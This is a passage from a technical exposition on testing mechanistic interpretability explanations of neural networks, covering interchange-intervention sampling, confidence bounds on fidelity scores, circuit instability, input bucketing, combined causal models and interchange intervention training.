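How much this matters depends on how the explanation is used. The three orders of addition make compatible predictions, so someone who wants to control the output can use any of them. The two readings of the final gate give different predictions for what happens if the second unit is on alone, which matters to anyone who plans to edit the network.

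Sun and Toneva suggest avoiding part of the problem by asking whether two networks share an explanation, without stating what it is. They make variants of each network by changing components that shouldn't matter, then check whether activations are as similar between the two networks as among variants of the same network. They tested this on 600 small transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Agreement averaged 0.43 between networks built on different sorting methods and 0.01 between networks that sort and networks that count. On IOI, agreement was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. But they made the IOI variants by altering components outside the published circuits. In GPT-2 small, heads outside the circuit affect the answer, so some of those variants may not work the same way as the original.

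## How many interventions does a claim of faithfulness need?

Suppose a high-level model has k variables and the dataset has n inputs. For any base input, each variable can keep its own value or take one from any of the n inputs, so the number of possible tests is n(n + 1)^k. With three variables and eight inputs, that makes 8 × 9³ = 5,832:

| Variables swapped | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.1% |
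| One | 192 | 3.3% |
| Two | 1,536 | 26.3% |
| Three | 4,096 | 70.2% |

Swapping one variable at a time covers only 192 of the possible tests. With 1,000 inputs, there are about a trillion tests, of which three million swap a single variable.

The high-level model doesn't distinguish all these tests. If each variable holds one bit, eight base inputs and eight settings of the three bits make only 64 different cases. But running one test per case is enough only if the network treats all activations that stand for the same bit alike, which is part of what the tests are for. Researchers therefore draw a sample, and the score depends on how they draw it. Suppose a network passes every test that swaps one variable or none, 90% of those that swap two, and 80% of those that swap three:

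| How the researcher draws the tests | Expected score |
|---|---|
| One variable swapped each time | 100% |
| Each variable swapped with probability 0.1 | 99.7% |
| Each variable swapped with probability 0.5 | 93.8% |
| All 5,832 tests equally likely | 83.3% |

All four scores are correct, but they measure different things. With a swap probability of 0.1, 73% of the tests swap nothing. A sampled score therefore applies to one distribution of inputs and interventions, and readers can't interpret it unless the researcher states that distribution. The same is true of the Causal Abstraction Error, which is also an average over random interventions.

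### A margin of error for the score

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes the distribution part of the definition. The fidelity of an explanation is

$$F = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; i \sim \mathcal{I}}\big[Z(x,i)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\mathcal{I}$ is the distribution of interventions, and Z measures, from 0 to 1, how far the network and the explanation disagree. If Z is 1 for a different answer and 0 for the same answer, F is the IIA.

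Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives the number of tests needed. To estimate F to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to run

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent tests. For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, m is 3.689 / 0.005, or 738 after rounding up. A margin of 0.01 takes 18,445. Neither number depends on how many variables or inputs there are, so 738 tests are as good for a trillion possible interventions as for 5,832. They do have to be independent draws. Pairing 28 inputs with each other in every way gives 784 tests, but these reuse the same 28 inputs and say less about new ones.

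The formula also assumes that the researcher chose one explanation before testing. Someone who tries 100 alignments and reports the best has 100 chances to get a high score by luck. Dividing δ by 100 corrects for this and raises the requirement to 1,659 tests for each alignment.

Another common practice is to check the score after each test and stop once it looks good. Each check is another chance to be wrong, so the ordinary margin no longer holds. Asiaee uses *confidence sequences*, intervals that stay valid however often one checks. The simplest kind allows an error probability of 6δ/(π²m²) after the m-th test. These probabilities add up to δ over all m, so the chance of ever being wrong is at most δ. A margin of 0.05 now takes many more tests, about 4,170.

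A second kind of confidence sequence is based on betting. For each possible value of the true average, an imaginary gambler bets that the results will deviate from it. If the value is right, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The method rules out any value whose gambler reaches that sum. The money grows fastest when the results vary little, as they do when nearly every test passes. In Asiaee's experiments, this method needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simple one.

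Researchers may also want to deliberately look for failures, which would bias a plain average of the test results. Suppose one joint swap makes up 1% of the intended distribution and always fails, while every other test passes. If researchers draw 70% of their tests from that distribution and use the other 30% to test the swap, it makes up 30.7% of all tests, so the plain average gives a failure rate of 30.7%. Weighting each test by its intended probability divided by its actual probability (0.01 / 0.307 for the swap) brings the estimate back to the correct 1%.

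This keeps the score valid but didn't make testing faster. The weighted method needed 131 tests to certify that one good explanation had a fidelity of at least 0.90, while ordinary sampling needed 64. A version that learned from earlier failures took a median of 118 tests to show that a poor explanation was below 0.70, compared with 88 for ordinary sampling. The poor explanation failed about 45% of its tests, so ordinary sampling found failures easily. The method should help more when failures are rare, but Asiaee's comparison doesn't include such a case.

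### The same explanation at two swap rates

Asiaee applied these methods to a small network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The explanations were reduced networks that kept only some of the 512 units in the second hidden layer. In each test, each kept unit had a fixed probability of taking its value from another image, in both the original and the reduced network. The score was the share of tests in which the two networks predicted the same digit.

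| Reduced network | Units kept | Score at swap probability 0.1 | Score at swap probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least variable units removed | 256 | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Units merged by learned maps | 256 | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Random units removed | 256 | 0.954 | 0.521 |
| Units merged by learned maps | 128 | 0.956 | 0.483 |
| Least variable units removed | 128 | 0.917 | 0.493 |

At a swap probability of 0.1, Asiaee could certify a fidelity of at least 0.90 for all five. At 0.5, none was close to that level. The two networks that keep 128 units also switch order, but their scores at 0.5 differ by only 0.01, which is less than the margin of 0.046, so the data don't support ranking them at that probability.

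The fall probably comes in part from the units that the explanation leaves out, which keep their values from the base image. When the reduced network keeps 256 units and the swap probability is 0.5, a test changes about 128 units in each network. That is half of the reduced network's units but only a quarter of the original's, so the original retains more information from the base image. At a probability of 0.1, the shares are 10% and 5%, and the mismatch seldom matters.

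The choice of Z also matters more at high swap probabilities. At probabilities up to 0.2, Asiaee's intervals overlapped whether Z compared answers, output distributions or raw scores. At 0.5, one explanation scored 0.674 when Z compared answers and 0.578 when it compared output distributions, and the intervals did not overlap.

Asiaee tested five IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, each with 3 to 13 heads, by copying their clean activations into runs on corrupted prompts. The score is the share of the clean logit difference that this restores, clipped to between 0 and 1. All five circuits scored between 0.959 and 0.972. With the betting method, certifying a score of at least 0.95 took 357 tests for the largest circuit and 840 for the smallest.

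That smallest circuit consists of three Name Mover Heads. Their clean activations already contain the results of earlier heads, so copying them restores the answer without showing that the three heads could compute it alone. Cutting off values above 1 also hides overshoot, so a patch that restores 150% of the difference on every prompt gets a perfect score. Asiaee acknowledges that the method certifies the estimate for a given metric and distribution, not that the metric captures the mechanism.

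### Rare failures behind a high score

A precise average can still hide a joint failure. In the earlier model with three variables and a swap probability of 0.1, the network could fail every time all three are swapped and pass otherwise. Such swaps make up one test in a thousand, so the true score would be 99.9%. In a sample of 738 tests, there is a 48% chance that none swaps all three. The researcher would then report a perfect score for an explanation that is wrong whenever all three variables are swapped.

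If a share ρ of the tests fails, finding at least one failure with probability 1 − β takes about ln(1/β)/ρ random tests. For ρ = 0.001 and 95% probability, that is 2,996 tests. Scoring swaps of one, two and three variables separately takes fewer. With 738 tests for each, or 2,214 in all, each score has a margin of error of 0.05, and the first swap of all three variables reveals the failure.

Separate scores don't help if the failure occurs only with one particular combination of values. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed measuring the largest discrepancy over all interventions, but random tests can't bound it unless they happen to cover every intervention. Ruling out a rare failure with few tests requires some prior knowledge of how the network might work.

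### Interventions that separate the candidates

In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) start from a complete list of candidate explanations and test only where the candidates disagree. In their simplest experiment, each image shows three MNIST digits in red or green ink: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. The pointer selects the right digit if the pointer is large (at least 5) and the left digit otherwise. The correct answer is whether the selected digit is large.

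In the ordinary images, large digits are always red and small ones always green. The networks have one internal unit per digit, which could respond to the digit's shape, to its colour, to either, or only to both together. With three digits, that makes 4³ = 64 candidates, all of which give the same output on every ordinary image.

Accuracy on ordinary images can't show whether the intended explanation, in which every unit responds to shape, is faithful. The 40 networks that fit the framework all scored at least 97.6%. The five trained only on images with matching colours scored 100% but responded to colour. On those five, the intended explanation mispredicted 52% of the interventions that changed one or two variables. Larger samples wouldn't have helped. Ordinary image classifiers trained on 60,000 images with matching colours made no errors on new images of the same kind, but their outputs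 differed from the shape rule's on half of all single changes to an image.

An intervention separates two candidates if they predict different outputs for it. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a limit on how many variables an intervention may change.
2. Run the cheapest intervention within the limit that separates two remaining candidates.
3. Discard every candidate that predicted the wrong output.
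4. Stop when no intervention within the limit separates the candidates that remain.

If the true explanation is on the list, it remains to the end because it never makes a wrong prediction. The remaining explanations all agree on every intervention within the limit, so they match the true one on all of those interventions, including the ones nobody ran. With a limit of two variables, there were 21 possible changes to an image, and the procedure never needed more than six. No procedure can guarantee finishing in fewer than six, since each yes-or-no answer at best halves a list of 64.

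The limit matters because the components interact. Changing the digit that the pointer doesn't select has no effect unless the pointer changes too. If the left and right digits differ in size, trying each change separately leaves four candidates, which differ on the unselected digit. If the digits have the same size, redirecting the pointer has no effect either, and 16 candidates remain. In both cases, a certificate for single changes is correct but doesn't cover joint changes.

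Khanzadeh and colleagues checked the certificates against every intervention within the limit and found no false ones in 53,496 runs where the true explanation was on the list. In a version with continuous colours, which has infinitely many candidates, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions out of about 212.

The certificates are reliable only if the true explanation is among the candidates. In ten further networks, the output did not depend on the pointer's unit and received the pointer through a separate route. All 64 candidates predict that changing this unit redirects the choice, so testing that prediction cannot separate them, and nothing in the procedure prompts a check of whether they are all wrong. When interventions on internal units were allowed, every certificate with a limit of two was false. Up to twenty additional random interventions exposed 93% of these false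 certificates.

A few well-chosen interventions can decide between candidate explanations, but random ones are needed to test whether the list of candidates includes the correct one. Twenty random tests have a 95% chance of exposing an error only if at least 15% of the possible interventions would reveal it. For a language model, nobody can write a list that is sure to include the correct explanation, and if a variable is spread over many neurons, we would also need to learn an alignment before we could start testing.

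### Circuits that change with the sample

Using data to find a circuit, and not only to test one, adds another source of error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched every connection in GPT-2 small on individual inputs from the IOI and Greater-Than tasks. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. When they used a fast method that estimates effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

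They then repeated the search for circuits on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with 1 billion parameters. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561 for resampled datasets, so two circuits of 100 connections would share about 72. The average was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The averages for paraphrasing and resampling aren't directly comparable, because the paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks.

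Changing the search method had a larger effect. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings gave a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.086. But some of the circuits were poor. For IOI in the same model, they had 3 to 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of inputs. We can't infer much about how stable a good circuit would be from the instability of circuits that don't work.

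Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Their own average overlap under resampling is well below 0.8.

Some of this variation comes from the scoring method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined a popular method that moves the input from corrupted to clean in small steps and averages the gradient over them. Suppose a component's activation rises by 1 in the first of two steps, when the gradient is 0, and does not change in the second, when the gradient is 10. The component has contributed nothing, but the method gives it a score of 5. Weighting each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step gives 0. In their experiments, circuits found with this weighting overlapped across samples at least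 as much as those found with the original method, and often more.

Wu and colleagues also explain why a circuit that does well on average can score terribly on a single input. The usual measure divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect. Effects of 0.21 for the circuit and 0.01 for the model give a ratio of 21, while effects of 0.6 and 0.8 give 0.75, even though the difference is 0.2 in both cases. In GPT-2 small, the extreme scores came mostly from inputs where the full model's effect was close to zero. Reporting the difference alongside the ratio would keep readers from misinterpreting these scores.

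Better scoring doesn't remove the variation between prompt templates. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped heavily within each group but hardly at all between them. An average over both groups would mix two circuits, and a larger sample would only estimate the mixture more precisely. In one case, they patched a circuit found on one prompt on another to promote plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

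## What can be done with an explanation that holds only in part?

An IIA of 0.78 can mean that an explanation is right for most inputs and wrong for the rest, or that it is slightly wrong everywhere. A researcher can then look for the inputs on which the explanation holds, use different high-level models for different inputs, or retrain the network until it fits the explanation.

### Finding the inputs where an explanation holds

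Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, sort inputs by which swaps succeed. They discard inputs that the network gets wrong and swap between every pair of the remaining ones, in both directions. Two inputs are *interchange-consistent* if the network matches the high-level model in both directions for every variable. The authors then build a graph in which each point is an input and each edge joins a consistent pair. If the explanation holds perfectly on a set of inputs, every two points in that set are joined by an edge.

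Finding the largest such set is computationally hard, so Li and colleagues use a greedy search. It starts from each of the ten inputs with the most connections and keeps adding whichever input leaves the group most densely connected, as long as the group has at least 98% of its possible connections. The search keeps the largest group, removes it from the graph and can repeat on what remains. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. This checks that the groups aren't an accident of the sample, and may show what distinguishes them.

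Li and colleagues' worked example is a version of GPT-2 small trained to read six symbols and compute (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃, where each of the three conditions compares two of the symbols and is true half the time. They deliberately began with a crude high-level model whose only variable was the output. Using DAS, they found a direction at token position 77 in layer 7 that matched this variable with an IIA of about 0.78.

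The score makes sense if the direction carries only o₃. Let o₄ stand for o₁ AND o₂. After a swap, the network combines o₃ from the source with o₄ from the base, while the high-level model predicts the source's whole output. The two differ only if o₃ is false on the source and o₄ differs between the inputs, which happens in 3/16 of cases. The expected IIA is therefore 0.81, close to the reported score. (A network that always answered True would get 0.63.) One can also work out which inputs should be connected:

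| o₄ | o₃ | Share of inputs | Connected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 37.5% | All inputs with o₄ false |
| False | True | 37.5% | All inputs with o₄ false, and those with both true |
| True | False | 12.5% | All inputs with o₄ true |
| True | True | 12.5% | All inputs with o₄ true, and those with only o₃ true |

The largest fully connected group contains the 75% of inputs with o₄ false. For these inputs, the output equals o₃, so a direction that carries o₃ can be mistaken for one that carries the output. The remaining inputs form a second group. Li and colleagues found this division, and classifiers could predict it from the truth values of the three conditions or from sparse autoencoder features. The missing variable is the one that separates the groups, in this case o₄. When Li and colleagues added it to the high-level model, they located it almost perfectly at position 81.

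Li and colleagues then repeated the procedure on o₄, using a weaker match at position 78, and report that the groups differed in o₁. This step is harder to follow, because a separate search located o₁ at position 78. If that position carries o₁, the groups should differ in o₂, just as a position carrying o₃ separated inputs by o₄. They describe the two passes as recovering the algorithm from scratch, but one of their classifiers received o₁, o₂ and o₃ as ready-made features, which someone studying an unfamiliar network wouldn't have.

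### Entity binding and factual recall

Li and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on prompts that list ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then ask about one of them. The high-level model has one variable, the position of the relevant statement in the list. Only 24% of pairs among 512 prompts were interchange-consistent. If those pairs were scattered at random, the largest group of prompts that were all consistent with one another would have only seven or eight members. Most of the prompts in the dense group asked about the first three statements or the last one. IIA within the group was 90% when new prompts were assigned by position and 98% when they were assigned by sparse autoencoder features.

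If all positions are equally common, those four positions cover 40% of the inputs but only 16% of the swaps, because both inputs in a swap have to be in the group. In a quarter of these pairs, both inputs are about the same position, so a swap that did nothing would pass. Even if all of those pass, an IIA of 90% means that the other pairs pass about 87% of the time, so the explanation does hold for this group.

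The result on factual recall is much weaker. Multi-task DAS looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1 8B that represents the language spoken in a city, but its IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%. The search for dense groups found two, English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. However, a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer at "English", so a swap that did nothing would pass every such test. The 98% therefore doesn't show that the subspace represents language even for these cities. The same problem affects the smaller group in the logic task, where the output is always True. A group is evidence for an explanation only if the variable takes different values within the group and changing the variable should change the answer.

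In the entity-binding task, the inputs outside the good group can also be explained. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had already found that position works well at the ends of a list and poorly in the middle. They designed swaps in which three possible mechanisms predict different answers. Suppose the base is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Tim. In the source, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. Copying the source's last-token state into the base should produce "jam" if that state carries the position, "ale" if it carries the name Ann, and "pie" if it carries a direct pointer to the answer.

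In lists of 20 entries, position alone accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Its effect there spreads over neighbouring entries, while the name and the pointer each favour a single entry. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in one high-level model, which predicted the network's distribution over next tokens with 95% agreement. This model also makes predictions for swaps between the middle and the ends, which a list of good inputs does not.

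### Different high-level models for different inputs

Sometimes no single model covers all the inputs, but several simple ones together cover most of them. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) define a *combined model*, which divides the inputs into groups and uses a different high-level model for each. For adding x, y and z, for instance, a combined model could add x and y first when x is at most 3, add y and z first when x is between 4 and 6, and add all three at once when x is larger. On any input, the variables that belong to the other groups have an empty value.

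One of the candidates is always the *trivial model*, whose only intermediate variable is the final answer. It fits any network that solves the task, but doesn't explain how. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure the *strength* of a combined model by how few inputs it leaves to the trivial one:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{number of inputs}}.$$

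The researcher chooses a minimum IIA, and the method searches for the strongest explanation that meets it. It builds a graph for each candidate, with a weight of 1 between two inputs if swaps work both ways, 0.5 if they work only one way, and 0 if they work neither way. It then finds the largest group of inputs on which any candidate reaches the minimum, assigns that group to the candidate, and repeats with the remaining inputs. Lowering the minimum gives a stronger but less faithful explanation.

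Pîslar and colleagues first trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. They could locate the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the full sum at layer 11. In the layers between, every candidate model except the trivial one held only in part. The model that computes x + y first did better than those that start with another pair, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no information about z when it processes y. In layer 7, combined models covered more of the 1,000 inputs than single models at a minimum IIA of 0.9 or above, but not at 0.8.

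The other task was to evaluate logical expressions with two truth values, an AND or OR, and up to three negations, which gives 64 possible inputs. Single models in layer 10 covered at most half of these with an IIA of 100%. Some combinations of two models covered 75%, and the best one covered 88%.

A method that locates nothing can match most of these numbers. If the swaps for a true-or-false variable have no effect on the network, swaps between inputs that share the variable's value still pass, and half of the 64 inputs share a value. A second useless alignment can then explain half of the rest, for a total of 75%, and only the 88% is higher. The alignments weren't useless, since each model covered every input at a minimum IIA of 0.8, and swaps with no effect would average only about 0.75. But the strength at 100% is poor evidence for the combined models. The search for alignments also used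 4,096 training pairs, as many as the task has, so most of the tested pairs had probably appeared in training.

### When local models stop explaining

If a researcher can use any number of groups, they can put each input in its own group. Every swap within a group then uses the same input as base and source, so every test passes. Even a few groups remove most of the tests. With four equal groups, only a quarter of all swaps stay within a group.

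A set of local models explains a network only if it includes a rule for assigning inputs to models. The rule must work on new inputs and be much shorter than a list of them. The statement positions in the entity-binding task provide such a rule, but the groups that Pîslar and colleagues found are lists of inputs from tasks small enough to test completely. The network must also have some way of choosing which algorithm to use. A combined model makes this choice directly from the input, without matching it to any component of the network.

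Swaps across groups can help to find that choice. In the addition example, take a source with x = 2 and a base with x = 5. The combined model ignores x + y for the base's group, so it predicts that copying this variable will have no effect. If the source and base are reversed, the source has an empty value for x + y, and the model makes no prediction. Researchers can run both swaps on the network, because it has some activation at that location on every input. The scores in the paper cover only swaps within groups.

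A failure on such a swap might mean that the same activations represent different things in the two groups, or that the network uses a variable that neither local model contains. In the logic task, the failures followed an exact pattern, with o₃ coming from the source and o₄ from the base. One model that includes both variables explains this pattern, and keeping two local models would have hidden that simpler explanation. If the network switches between algorithms, a researcher should be able to find the component that does the switching and intervene on it.

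### Training the network to fit the model

*Interchange intervention training* (IIT) changes the network instead of the explanation. Geiger and colleagues introduced it in the 2022 paper that also defined IIA. For a variable V matched with components Π(V), training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{b}\sum_{s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; N^{\theta}_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\Big),$$

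where θ stands for the network's weights and Loss penalises any difference between the network's output and the high-level model's answer. DAS uses the same swaps but leaves the weights unchanged. In IIT, the error signal travels back through both the base run and the source run, so weights below the swapped components receive two updates. If the loss reaches zero for all pairs of inputs, the network passes every swap of V. With several variables, Geiger and colleagues train each one separately, with the others absorbed into the rest of the high-level model.

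They wanted networks that generalise better and are easier to interpret. In one task, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. At each position, the test images contain digits that the training images leave out.

| Training method | Accuracy on test images | IIA on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 20.6% |
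| IIT, swapping only within a position | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| IIT, also swapping between positions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Extra images with swapped quadrants | 90.9% | 92.0% |

IIT helped only when it also copied activations from one position to another, which gave the network examples of digits in positions where they never appeared in the training images. Without this copying, IIA was 99.5% on training images but 16.9% on test images. A network trained to fit a high-level model therefore needs testing on new inputs as much as any other network.

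On a task of following written commands in a grid, IIT raised accuracy on new colour combinations from 56% to 74%, but barely helped with a new direction of movement (0% to 0.3%). In a third experiment, on whether one sentence follows from another, IIT gave BERT nearly perfect accuracy and IIA. Training on extra sentences also gave perfect accuracy but a very low IIA, so the resulting network gave the same answers without fitting the explanation.

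Researchers have since used IIT to build networks for testing interpretability methods. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found that the unmapped components of IIT networks often affected the output even at an IIA of 100%. They therefore added a second loss that penalises the network if swapping an unmapped component changes its answer. Their benchmark contains 86 small transformers trained this way, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. In the models they tested, unmapped components had little effect when swapped or set to average values, but setting some of them to zero still changed the output. The extra loss, as written in the paper, swaps only one unmapped component at a time, so it could miss two that affect the output only in combination.

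The training doesn't always work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add networks for 30 more programs, but 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on held-out inputs, and one program didn't compile in time. *CAuSE* (2025) uses a version of the IIT loss to produce natural-language explanations of multimodal classifiers.

IIT can't explain an already trained network, because it changes the mechanism to be explained. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that the researcher supplies the high-level model and training then imposes it. Success shows that the network can learn this structure, but not that the structure was there before. IIT is useful to someone who can replace the original network with the one IIT produces.

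### What happens to an unmodelled interaction

In the logic task, the original explanation left out o₄, whose value determines whether a swap of o₃ can change the answer. Bucketing reveals this interaction because the failed swaps separate inputs by o₄. A combined model could confine the interaction by using the original explanation for the 75% of inputs with o₄ false and the trivial model for the rest. It would score perfectly while ignoring the 37.5% of swaps that cross between the groups. IIT would try to remove the interaction by training the network to carry the whole output at one location, which would have to be later than position 77 because that position comes before the last symbol. This would produce a different network and leave unexplained how the original one combined o₃ with o₄.

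IIT may also leave some of an interaction in place even when the score reaches 100%. In the small AND network that went from 81.25% to 100% after one update, each neuron still receives 0.05 from the other neuron's input. The update mainly strengthened each neuron's response to its own input, so the 0.05 no longer changes any answer.

All three methods can miss an interaction that appears only in joint swaps. The claim that A, B and C play no part in the majority network passes every test that swaps only one of them. Bucketing would therefore put all the inputs in one perfect group, a combined model would assign them all to the same explanation, and IIT would have nothing to correct. Li and colleagues mostly studied explanations with one variable, and they warn that large groups may be hard to find when variables interact. The graph would also need to change, because a connection between two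 inputs can't represent a swap that takes A from one source and B from another.
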